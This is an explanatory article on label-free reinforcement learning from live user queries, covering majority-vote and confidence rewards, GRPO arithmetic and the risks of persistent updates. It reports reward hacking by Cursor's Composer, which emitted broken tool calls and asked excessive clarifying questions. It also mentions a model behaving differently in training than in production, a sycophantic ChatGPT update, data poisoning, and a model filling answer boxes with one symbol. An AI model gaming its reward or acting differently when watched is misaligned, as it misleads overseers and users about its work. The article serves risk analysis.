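# Label-free reinforcement learning on user queries: risks of models that keep training after release

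## The training loop and the terms it needs

Label-free reinforcement learning trains a language model on questions whose answers nobody has supplied. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a rule assigns it a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model so that outputs with high rewards become more frequent. The reward usually comes from a known correct answer or from human ratings. Label-free methods instead compute a self-generated reward from the model's own outputs, for example from how often its answers to one question agree, or from how confident it is in them. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) covers eight earlier methods of this kind, all from 2025 or 2026. One of them is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, applied to unlabeled test questions in mathematics and science. The method raised the score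 of one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on the AIME 2024 competition problems.

The queries that users send to a released model, called its production traffic, also come without answers, and they far outnumber the questions in any benchmark. A provider could run label-free training on these queries every day and serve the updated model to everyone. Zuo and colleagues used only fixed sets of questions in their experiments and list learning from continuously arriving data as future work.

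### One turn of the loop

Suppose a user asks how many ways six people can sit around a circular table, counting rotations as the same. The right answer is 120. The training system has the model respond to the query eight times, and the responses differ because sampling is random. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives response $y$ to query $x$. Each sampled response used for training is called a rollout.

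A program extracts the final answer from each rollout. In this example, five rollouts end in 720 (the answer for a straight bench) and three end in 120. Under TTRL's rule, the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, which training treats as correct even though neither the user nor anyone else has confirmed it. The five rollouts that match it get a reward of 1 and the other three get 0. An optimiser then changes the weights to make 720 slightly more likely. The provider saves the new weights as a checkpoint and uses it to answer the next users.

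When the next query arrives, the changed model supplies both the answers and the votes. Zuo and colleagues count this as a strength because a better model produces better votes. In their run with a small model on AMC competition problems, the accuracy of single answers and of majority votes rose together. But a model that has become worse at some kind of question also produces worse pseudo-labels for it.

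Finding the majority answer takes much more compute than answering a query. Zuo and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question to find the majority and trained on 32 of them, whereas a user's question normally needs one. A provider would therefore probably train on only some of its users' queries, and the rule for selecting them would become part of the loop.

### How a reward changes the weights

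The step from scores to new weights uses a policy gradient. If $J$ is the average reward the model can expect on a query, the direction in which the weights should move is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains this kind of formula as the product of two terms. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction in weight space that makes response $y$ more likely, and the reward sets how far to go in that direction. The update is the average of this product over sampled rollouts. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, write the TTRL update in this form, with the majority-vote reward in place of $r(y)$. The formula works with any number as the reward. It also treats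 the pseudo-label as given, although the pseudo-label came from the same weights that the update will change.

Raw rewards make for noisy updates, so practical methods subtract a baseline, some estimate of the reward that the model would get on this query anyway. Subtracting it leaves the average direction of the update unchanged and makes individual updates steadier. The Chinese company DeepSeek proposed a cheap way to get a baseline in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where it introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Older algorithms trained a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate the baseline. GRPO samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same query and compares them with one another:

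$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{sd}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

$A_i$ is the advantage of rollout $i$, which replaces the raw reward in the policy gradient. Training makes a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In the seating example, the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so the advantage is about +0.77 for each rollout ending in 720 and about −1.29 for each one ending in 120. Training therefore makes the wrong answer, 720, more likely and the right answer, 120, less likely. The advantages would be the same if 720 were correct.

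A unanimous group changes nothing, because every reward equals the mean. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about rewards from an outside checker. When nearly all rollouts in a group get the same score, the group contributes little to the update, regardless of how many rollouts were wrong. When 31 of 32 rollouts agree, dividing by the standard deviation gives each of the 31 an advantage of only about +0.18 and the lone dissenter about −5.6. Under majority voting, a rare correct answer to a question the model usually gets wrong is therefore discouraged more strongly than any other rollout in its group. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division.

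### Limits on how far the model moves

The full GRPO objective adds two restraints to the advantage:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right].$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of rollout $i$ under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that sampled it. Once an update has moved this ratio past $1 \pm \varepsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of the advantage, the gradient for that rollout becomes zero. Since the sampling weights are at most a few steps old, clipping restrains a single update but does not limit the total change over a thousand updates.

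The KL divergence measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy from before training. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over responses $y$ from the current model $\pi_\theta$. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as the current model gives more probability to responses that were improbable under the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the training objective penalises this divergence.

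*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) starts from a simple objective, expected reward minus the KL penalty, with a reward of 1 for the majority answer and 0 for any other. The optimal policy under this objective shows how much restraint a given $\beta$ provides. It multiplies the reference probability of every majority response by $e^{1/\beta}$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that started at 62.5 percent would end at about 82 percent. With $\beta = 0.04$, the coefficient in *DeepSeekMath*, the multiplier is about 72 billion, and the majority answer would take practically all the probability. GRPO rescales advantages, which changes these figures but not the direction of the shift. One real update, as He and colleagues point out, covers only part of the distance to this optimum, but a loop on live traffic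 makes a great many updates.

Some developers also update the reference model during training. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with $\beta$ set to 0.001, and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The penalty then limits only the drift since the last replacement. Many training set-ups for reasoning models switch the penalty off, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If a provider never stops training, a fixed reference would hold back useful learning as well as harmful drift, while a moving one would not limit total drift. In either case, the training run computes the penalty only on the queries in its own batches, so a small value is no assurance about how the model now behaves on other queries.

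### Where the reward comes from

DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the TTRL models learned through the same algorithm, but their rewards $r_i$ came from different sources. DeepSeek compared mathematical answers with known solutions and ran code against prepared test cases, so the reward came from an outside checker. He and colleagues emphasize that a compiler or proof checker applies the same standard when the model changes, whereas a reward from the model's own probabilities can draw only on what the model already contains.

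Users' reactions can also provide a training signal. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, already trains on these reactions and serves the resulting checkpoints to its customers. The method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) treats a user's next message as hindsight about the model's previous answer. Users can be mistaken or malicious, and the answers they like can be wrong. Still, a programmer who deletes broken code provides information that the model did not have.

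A self-generated reward adds no outside information about whether an answer is correct. Answers that a model agrees on across repeated attempts are often correct, and the gains from TTRL on mathematics support this. But a confident mistake earns the same reward as a confident correct answer. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks the signals that drive self-improvement from formal verifiers, the strongest, to a model's assessment of itself, the weakest. It observes that the improvement researchers have demonstrated follows this ranking.

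### How long an update lasts

The phrase "test-time training" covers updates that last for very different lengths of time. An update may last for only a single request. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026) analyses a service in which updates last for one conversation. The service stores them in an adapter, a small set of extra weights beside the unchanged main model. The adapter starts at zero, changes after each user query except the last, and is discarded when the session ends. The update rule is self-supervised and uses only the query text, so it is not reinforcement learning, but the security risk also applies to reinforcement learning on user queries. Each query is also training data, so whoever chooses the queries can steer the adapter. As long as the service discards the adapter, this affects only that person's own session.

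A provider could also keep an update for one customer. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor is exploring models tailored to particular organisations. Or the provider could keep the update for everyone, so that one person's query affects the answers a stranger receives later. A persistent update is one that the provider keeps and that affects later requests.

These cases differ little mathematically. *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports an experiment with a system that normally generates a new adapter for every query. The researchers combined the adapters for half of a benchmark's questions into one shared adapter, then used it unchanged on the other half. The shared adapter retained useful information. This result is encouraging for pooling learning across users, but it also suggests that a harmful update could spread between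 users in the same way, which the experiment did not test. TTRL's update rule does not specify what happens to the weights after training, so the provider decides how long to keep them.

### The risk

The risk comes from persistent updates, shared by all users, that are based on queries anyone can write and a reward nobody outside the model checks. If the provider discards the updates, the damage ends with the session, and if it keeps them separate for each customer, the damage stays with that customer. If it trains only on queries from people it trusts, strangers cannot influence the updates. A sound outside checker would have reversed the rewards for the eight rollouts about the circular table.

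Chen and colleagues distinguish a closed loop, in which a system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review, from arrangements in which an automatic signal drives the training but people audit the outcome and decide what to release. Nearly all the work they survey is of the second kind. A provider could run label-free training on live queries without checking the rewards and still test every checkpoint before release. An important practical question is whether those tests would catch the damage in time.

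The direct evidence comes from conditions much more controlled than live traffic. Zuo and colleagues trained on each benchmark separately, going through the questions between 10 and 80 times, with models of up to 32 billion weights. Khattar and colleagues came closer to real traffic by mixing harmful or ordinary requests into a set of mathematics problems, because a deployed model has to refuse some queries and complete others. Their models had at most 8 billion weights, and their runs lasted a few hundred steps. In live traffic, many queries would arrive only once, from people with their own purposes, and a request for a cover letter has no final answer that a majority vote over eight rollouts could select. The algebra of the update is the same at any scale, but the speed and size of its effects may differ.

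The loop can fail when the model's answers agree but are wrong, or when the model collapses after many updates, with its self-generated reward still rising while accuracy falls. It can also fail when the mix of queries shifts, when users change their behaviour in response to the model, or when someone deliberately poisons the training data. Training can change what the model refuses and weaken its reasoning. Monitoring that relies on the model's own scores can miss these problems, and a rollback to an earlier checkpoint can come too late.

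## Systems that already learn from live use

Cursor already runs most of this loop with Composer, an agent in its coding assistant that reads a customer's files, runs commands and edits code. The main difference from label-free training is that the reward comes from customers' reactions. Other systems from 2026 rely more on the model's own judgement, but their updates reach only one customer at a time, or no real users.

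### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor first used this approach on Tab, its autocomplete model. According to a ZenML case study, Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours after deploying a Tab checkpoint to collect enough data for the next training step. Daily Dose of Data Science reports that Cursor described the Composer version of the approach, which it calls "real-time RL", in March 2026.

Software in the customer's editor records how people respond to Composer's work. According to Jackson and colleagues, Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of words) from interactions with the current checkpoint, turns the reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs the new checkpoint through several test suites, including its own CursorBench, and deploys it if it finds no significant regression. The whole cycle takes about five hours, so a customer may work with several versions of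 Composer in one day.

The cycle is short because the policy gradient assumes that the model being trained also produced the rollouts, and data from older checkpoints breaks that assumption. Jackson and colleagues report that even fresh data gives a noisy signal and requires large batches. Stale data would also make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

A label-free loop does not have this constraint because it needs only the text of the queries. A provider could sample new rollouts on yesterday's queries from the latest weights and make hundreds of updates before anyone used the resulting model. This is convenient, but it removes the contact with users that Cursor's method requires every few hours.

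Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different customers different versions over the same period. Composer's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3 percent. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures are close to what training rewards, and an edit can stay in a codebase because nobody has noticed the bug in it, so these results are better evidence that the optimisation worked than that the code improved.

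### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Jackson and colleagues consider it a larger risk in live training than in simulation, because the model can exploit a flaw anywhere between data collection and the reward formula. They describe two cases of it.

The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run a terminal. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer began to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. This can happen without any intention to cheat. Suppose a valid attempt at a hard task receives −1 four times out of five and +1 otherwise, with no baseline subtracted. Its average reward is −0.6, while a discarded attempt counts as zero. Training on the valid attempts makes valid calls less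 likely on such tasks, and some of the lost probability can go to broken ones. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

The second case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer received no penalty for code it did not write, so it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants such questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not discourage Composer from asking too many, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward function. Cursor does not say how many customers had used the affected checkpoints by then.

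### Whether users would expose a self-rewarded model

Jackson and colleagues also argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live training. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score and nothing contradicts it, but real customers want their work done. If the reward captures what they want, a model that earns more of it is a better model, and each hack reveals a flaw to fix.

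This argument depends mostly on whether the reward captures what customers want, and in both of Cursor's cases it did not. People who received a broken tool call were presumably annoyed, but Cursor's pipeline had discarded those examples. Cursor discovered the excess of clarifying questions because it was monitoring Composer's behaviour as well as its reward. Users can also reward the wrong thing, as OpenAI found in 2025 when it withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered people.

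The argument is weaker still when the reward comes from the model. Suppose the user who asked about the circular table knows that the answer is 120 and complains about 720. In a loop like Cursor's, the complaint could lower the reward for 720. Under majority voting, the reward depends only on the eight rollouts, so training continues to favour 720 despite the complaint, and the growing agreement among rollouts looks like progress.

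A provider could still collect complaints separately and have someone monitor them. This would work fairly well for code, because users notice when a program crashes, but badly for questions people ask because they don't know the answer. Someone who needed the number of seatings would copy down 720 without complaining.

### Two research systems

A team at Microsoft Research dispensed with the reward altogether. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, had models play text games, read the records of their own games and write down general lessons. Training then moved the lessons into the weights. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, sees the lessons $e$ and the game so far, $x$. The student sees only $x$ and writes a response of $T$ tokens. Training minimises the loss

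$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, q_t)\right],$$

where $p_t$ is the student's probability distribution for token $t$, given $x$ and the response so far, and $q_t$ is the teacher's, given $e$ as well. The loss is small when the student, without the lessons, predicts each next token much as the teacher does with them. The updated model then plays new games and the cycle repeats. This technique is called self-distillation, because teacher and student are the same model with different information.

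In Frozen Lake, one of the games, the player must cross a three-by-three grid with two holes, and the researchers withheld the rules. A 1.7-billion-weight model solved 7.3 percent of the test maps at first, 23.8 percent with its own lessons in the prompt, and 31.1 percent after training on them. Training on lessons from a larger model helped less, raising the score to 22.7 percent. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a 4-billion-weight model improved from 7.5 to 21.4 percent after training on lessons, but only to 7.8 percent after training on the raw game records. Nearly all the benefit therefore depended on the model's interpretation of what had happened.

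Nobody checks that interpretation. Dong and colleagues generated ten sets of lessons and drew on them at random during training, without selecting the best. The games provide a correction by reporting when a move hits a wall or lands in a hole. A conversation about tax law usually provides nothing comparable, and a wrong lesson from it would enter the weights just as a right one would.

Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built something closer to a commercial service in *CLaaS* ("continual learning as a service"). Their server answers requests while it trains an adapter on stored rollouts, and it loads each new version into the running model. In their test, a model with 8 billion weights had to follow a set of rules while a second model tried to persuade it to break them, changing its attacks as the first one improved. A verifier checked whether each response followed the rules, so the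 reward came from outside the model.

The untrained model complied in 27.2 percent of cases. Training on 100 scenarios with the best method, a form of self-distillation, raised this to 75.2 percent, while putting examples from earlier scenarios in the prompt gave only 24.1 percent. With one of the other algorithms, results improved as the researchers kept rollouts in use for longer, up to 25 updates, but training became unstable at 50. A provider that trains on a backlog of old conversations could see the same instability.

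Fallah and colleagues could not use GRPO, because each scenario happens only once and GRPO needs a group of attempts at the same task. Majority voting also needs repeated attempts. A provider can sample eight answers to a question about a table, but it cannot let an agent send the same email eight times. Label-free training on agents' work would need copies of the environment or a different kind of self-generated reward. Fallah and colleagues plan to move to a fully self-supervised reward, drawn from text in the environment and from language models acting as judges.

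### Models trained for one customer

Commercial systems for businesses already use such judges. Denton (2026), in *Bringing Continual Learning into Enterprises*, describes how Applied Compute trains agents on its customers' production records. Some customers hand over a single batch of records, and Denton says many businesses are still at this stage. Others could collect a batch at the end of each day and train the next version on it. A few are starting to update models while those models serve requests.

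Applied Compute also uses self-distillation, but with a hint instead of the lessons. The hint may describe a known fault, such as a support agent granting refunds too readily, or address what the model has just done. A language model judge chooses where to insert the hint and which of the teacher's tokens the student should learn. The method doesn't need a correct answer, and Denton says business tasks often don't have one. Of the commercial systems here, this one comes closest to using a self-generated reward, although a hint about refunds still contains information from the business.

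In one experiment, researchers tried to make a coding agent with up to eighty turns submit its work before turn forty. A hint about the approaching deadline raised the submission rate from about 22 to 60 percent, but the share of solutions that passed the tests stayed about the same.

Another company, Trajectory, has tried self-distillation on much larger models. *Scaling up Continual Learning* (Malde, 2026) reports that training became unstable at around 120 billion weights on tasks with 50 to 100 tool calls. Accuracy became erratic, tool-call errors increased and the models filled their reasoning with words such as "wait" and "maybe". Hints could also give away too much. In one mathematics example, the hint revealed the answer and the resulting reasoning worked backwards from it. After several fixes, the 120-billion-weight model did better on a set of long agent tasks than one trained with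 ordinary reinforcement learning, though Malde gives no scores. These problems are a reason for caution about results from models with 1.7 or 8 billion weights. Malde calls Trajectory's present practice "pseudo-continual" because the company collects data from live use but trains on it in offline batches and then uploads the model again. He says a complete real-time system is still far away.

Engram, a start-up that launched in June 2026, wants each team to have its own model. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, an interview with two Engram founders, Jessy Lin says the company mostly trains adapters, using a mix of supervised training, reinforcement learning and distillation. Engram's website describes the models as "always training", but the founders do not say how often the served weights change. The launch announcement, *Engram Launches with $98M to Build AI That Actually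 Knows Your Organization* (2026), which appeared on the site Venture Capital Access Online, promises each customer a unique memory and names Microsoft and Notion among the companies testing the models. The Microsoft 365 project was still a pilot in late August, according to AI Engineer's *Engram*.

Engram's model generates part of its own training material. *Scaling Compute on Context* (Morris, 2026) describes a loop in which a model writes training tasks from a customer's documents, trains on them and then writes harder ones. The gains levelled off in Engram's early experiments, and Morris presents continued improvement as a research goal. Even if each customer has a separate model, an error in one memo could affect the answers that everyone on that customer's team receives.

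### How near practice has come

| System | Source of the learning signal | Who receives the update | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's Composer | Customers' reactions | Customers served the new checkpoint | In production |
| Online Experiential Learning | The model's own lessons from game feedback | No real users | Research |
| CLaaS | An outside verifier | No real users | Prototype |
| Applied Compute | Hints from the business or based on the model's latest work | One business | Mostly single batches |
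| Trajectory | The same model with a hint | Businesses with early access | Offline batches |
| Engram | Customer documents and tasks the model writes from them | One team or company | Pilots and partnerships |
| Label-free loop on open traffic | The model's agreement with itself or its confidence | Every user | Reported by none of these developers |

None of these developers reports running a purely self-rewarded loop on open traffic. A provider could run one without announcing it, so their silence is only weak evidence that nobody does. Cursor already trains on live use and deploys the new weights to customers several times a day, and Applied Compute already trains without correct answers. To build such a loop, a provider would mainly have to combine the two and leave out the information that comes from customers.

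### Reasons for and against

The strongest commercial attraction of training on live use is the amount of data. Malde estimates, without giving a source, that language models process hundreds of trillions of tokens a day, while new benchmark tasks are becoming expensive because some take many hours or days to complete. Live data is also more realistic than simulated data. Jackson and colleagues found users much harder to simulate than computers. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano says the model can sometimes distinguish a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently in training than in production.

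A company can do this without building its own base model. Composer 2.5, a later version, builds on Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot has released, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Such training loops may therefore spread well beyond the largest laboratories.

Another advantage of a self-generated reward is that it does not depend on user reactions. Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect that agents will work unattended for longer and that reactions will become rarer but clearer, because users will be judging finished work. A provider with many queries and few reactions would have more reason to let the model score itself.

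A provider with plenty of user reactions has little reason to rely on agreement among the model's own answers. This may be the simplest explanation for why companies that train on live use rely on other signals. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* warns that a model that keeps changing can absorb bad feedback, lose old abilities, leak information or become impossible to audit. Confidentiality matters especially to businesses, and Karanam's *Continual Learning* discusses ways to learn from interactions without training on customer data. Even Engram's chief executive, Dan Biderman, says in the Sequoia interview that it is "pretty hard" to train on such data without destroying the model.

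Stored notes offer some of the same benefits without a weight update. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT stores details about its users and that the coding tool Claude Code takes notes on their preferences. Notes from one user can also help others. In *Experience Scaling* (2025), lessons stored from one user's questions improved the answers to other users' questions on the same topic, until the gains levelled off. A provider can read a bad note and delete it, which it cannot easily do with a change spread over billions of weights. Even with notes, providers still have an incentive to train. Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning made models 7 to 20 percentage points more accurate at using the same fixed set of notes.

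## How a model scores its own answers

A provider that cannot rely on user reactions needs a reward it can compute from the model's outputs alone. Some methods sample several responses to a query and reward agreement among them. Others measure the model's confidence as it writes a response, or have the model grade the response afterwards. All of these methods rely on a correlation between some measurable property of the output and correctness, and training strengthens mistakes wherever that correlation fails.

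### The formulas

Suppose the model has written a response $y$ of $T$ tokens to a query $x$. Let $p_t$ be its probability distribution for token $t$, given the query and the response so far. The first five rewards below come from a comparison by He and colleagues. For the last reward, the model judges its own response.

| Reward | Formula | High when |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | $\mathbf{1}[a(y)=\hat a]$ | The answer matches the most common one |
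| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \parallel p_t)$ | The distributions are far from uniform |
| Token entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)$ | One token dominates at each step |
| Trajectory entropy | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p_t(y_t)$ | The sampled tokens were likely on average |
| Sequence probability | $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$ | The response as a whole was likely |
| Self-judgment | $J_\theta(x,y)$ | The model gives its response a good grade |

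Here $a(y)$ is the final answer in the response and $\hat a$ is the most common answer among the rollouts. The bracket equals 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The entropy $H(p_t) = -\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$ is zero when one token has probability 1 and largest when all tokens are equally likely. $J_\theta(x,y)$ is the grade the model produces with its current weights $\theta$ when prompted to evaluate $y$.

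Majority voting relies on correct rollouts agreeing with one another more often than incorrect ones do. For example, a model can make many different errors when counting the ways to seat six people around a circular table, but only one count is correct, so an answer that recurs often is probably right. This fails when one mistake is especially common, such as counting rotations of the same seating as different and getting 720.

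Confidence rewards are based on the assumption that a model is more certain when it is right. They need no final answer, so they can score both poems and arithmetic. But they do not distinguish whether the model is confident in a fact or only in the wording. A response full of stock phrases scores well even if its content is false, because its tokens are predictable.

The formulas also have side effects. Sequence probability multiplies the token probabilities, which favours short responses. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.8 each give 0.107, while a hundred tokens at 0.97 give only 0.048, although each token in the longer response is much more probable. Averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities gives the longer response the higher score, but then a model can raise its score by adding predictable, repetitive text. He and colleagues observed both distortions in training.

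### Eight rollouts, three answers

Suppose instead that four of the eight rollouts about the circular table end in 720, three in 120 and one in 60 (the count if mirror images are treated as the same). Under majority voting, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the four rollouts ending in 720 get an advantage of +1 and the other four get −1. Training pushes down each rollout ending in 120, the right answer, as hard as the one ending in 60, even though 120 was one vote short of a tie.

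Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, give the general formula. If a share $v$ of the rollouts supports the majority answer, GRPO's advantages are

$$A_{\text{agree}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-v}{v}}, \qquad A_{\text{differ}} = -\sqrt{\frac{v}{1-v}}.$$

When seven of eight rollouts agree, the normalized advantage is about +0.38 for each majority answer and −2.65 for the dissenting one. A unanimous vote doesn't change the model, so the query neither reinforces nor corrects a mistake that all eight rollouts share.

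### Why voting worked in 2025

TTRL, which uses 64 votes per question, did better than this example might suggest. Five of the six models in the main comparison by Zuo and colleagues at least doubled their scores on AIME 2024, and the sixth rose from 26.9 to 46.7 percent. A model with 1.5 billion weights rose from 32.7 to 73.0 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. On another mathematics benchmark, that model's single answers after training were over 20 points more accurate than its majority votes had been before training, so it had learned more than to repeat those votes.

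One exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 29.1 to 27.7 percent. Gains were also smaller on harder problems. The 1.5-billion-weight model gained 45 points on the easiest level of MATH-500 and 17 on the hardest. Its average response on the easiest level shrank from 2,339 to 624 tokens, which suggests that it learned, in part, to state an answer promptly in the expected form.

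Zuo and colleagues attribute much of the success on hard questions to what they call a "lucky hit". At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was right for only 37 percent of the questions, yet 92 percent of the rewards matched those the true answers would have produced. The model's answers were so scattered that the most common one made up only 16.6 percent of the total. Even when the pseudo-label was wrong, most wrong rollouts differed from it and so correctly received 0.

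The 92 percent reward accuracy counts correct zeros, so it can be high even when training encourages only a wrong answer. Suppose eight rollouts are all wrong, with two ending in 720 and the other six in six different numbers. The pseudo-label is then 720, and six of the eight rewards are correct because those six rollouts receive a 0. The two that end in 720 receive a 1, and GRPO gives them an advantage of +1.73. Whenever the pseudo-label is wrong, every positive reward goes to a wrong rollout.

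### Using the whole vote

A majority vote treats 4/3/1 and 4/1/1/1/1 alike. Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this discards useful information, because the right answer is often present in a minority of the rollouts. Their method, DARE, starts by giving each answer $a$ the reward

$$\hat p(a) = \frac{n(a)/(u(a)+\epsilon)}{\sum_{a'} n(a')/(u(a')+\epsilon)},$$

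where $n(a)$ is the number of rollouts ending in $a$, $u(a)$ is the average token entropy in those rollouts, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

If the three answers about the table have the same entropy, the rewards are 0.5 for 720, 0.375 for 120 and 0.125 for 60. GRPO turns these into advantages of about +0.77, −0.26 and −2.32, so training lowers the probability of the right answer, 120, much more slowly than under majority voting. If the rollouts ending in 120 have half the entropy of the others, 120 gets the highest reward, about 0.55.

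DARE also drops very rare answers and adds a bonus for uncommon answers with low entropy. GRPO's rescaling cancels the bonus when all the entropies are equal, so in this example 120 gains only if the model was more certain in the three rollouts that produced it than in the other five. Du and colleagues observe that correct minority answers often have low entropy, but a wrong minority answer would benefit in the same way if the model was confident in it.

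They also prove that majority voting is biased when rollouts are correlated, for instance because they share an early misreading of the question. "Biased" here means that the expected correctness of the majority answer differs from that of a single rollout. That would also be true if the vote were always right, so the theorem does not show that voting is harmful. Their experiment is more informative. When they changed the sampling settings so that rollouts overlapped more, accuracy fell sharply under TTRL and more gradually under DARE.

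With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DARE scored 19.8 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8 percent for TTRL. That benchmark has only 30 problems, so the difference is about one problem. The average over five benchmarks rose from 41.5 to 44.2 percent.

*RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) also weakens the influence of doubtful votes. It treats each distinct answer in turn as the pseudo-label, computes the GRPO loss for it, and combines the losses with weights that depend on the vote shares. If the weights are proportional to the votes, the combined advantages in the 4/3/1 example are about +0.16 for 720, −0.06 for 120 and −0.46 for 60. The wrong answer, 720, still gains, but only about a sixth as much as under majority voting. *RESTRAIN* itself uses a Gaussian curve for the weights, which changes these figures.

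RESTRAIN has two further rules for queries on which the model's answers vary widely. If the most common answer has fewer than three of 16 votes, RESTRAIN treats every rollout as wrong and makes all of them less likely. It also shrinks the update for any query on which answers from a frozen copy of the original model showed little agreement. The frozen copy matters because agreement among the trained model's answers can rise during training without any gain in accuracy.

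Yu and colleagues used RESTRAIN to train Qwen3-4B-Base on 14,000 mathematics problems. The model's average score over six benchmarks rose from 38.0 to 51.0 percent, compared with 42.2 percent under TTRL and 51.4 percent when trained with the true answers. RESTRAIN came this close to training with true answers in large part because it did better on a science benchmark. On the four mathematics benchmarks alone, RESTRAIN averaged 46.1 percent, compared with 49.0 percent for training with true answers. With a second model, the gap between the two methods over all six benchmarks was nearly four points.

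The choice of threshold also mattered, since raising it from three votes to five significantly reduced accuracy. Yu and colleagues could measure this drop because their benchmarks have known answers. A provider would need a fixed test set to choose such a threshold, and might have to choose again as the queries change.

*TTVS* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects votes on several versions of the same question. The model rewords a query if between 12.5 and 87.5 percent of its rollouts give the majority answer, and one of the training modes pools the votes across versions. Qwen3-4B scored 90.3 percent on MATH-500 with TTVS, compared with 85.0 percent with TTRL. Pooling helps when a mistake depends on the wording, but a model that ignores rotations will probably answer 720 to every version. The rewording prompt also includes the majority answer, so a wrong answer could influence the new questions.

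### Queries without a short answer

All these voting methods need a program that finds the final answer in each rollout and checks whether two answers are the same. In mathematics, the model typically writes its answer in a marked box, and the program compares the contents. Small errors in either step can change the vote. If the three correct rollouts wrote "120", "5!" and "one hundred and twenty", and the program treated these as different, the right answer would have one vote instead of three. Chen and colleagues warn in *JURY-RL* that a model can also exploit the box by putting the same common symbol in it in every rollout, which produces perfect agreement without solving the problem.

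A cover letter, a summary or advice about a quarrel has no short final answer to vote on. He et al. name this as a limit of voting, since many general tasks lack a suitable rule for comparing answers. A provider could train only on queries with short answers, but those are an unrepresentative part of the model's work.

One substitute is to group responses by meaning. The EMPO method gives a response $y$ the reward $|C(y)|/G$, where $C(y)$ is the cluster of rollouts that mean the same as $y$ and $G$ is the number of rollouts. Two differently worded paragraphs can then count as the same answer to a factual question. But a program or model has to do the grouping, and its errors affect the reward.

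Clustering also makes little sense for tasks where good responses should differ. If a model writes eight cover letters, the largest cluster probably contains the most conventional ones. A letter built around an unusual detail of the applicant's career may be alone in its cluster and receive the lowest reward. Repeated training would therefore favour typical letters, regardless of what employers think of them.

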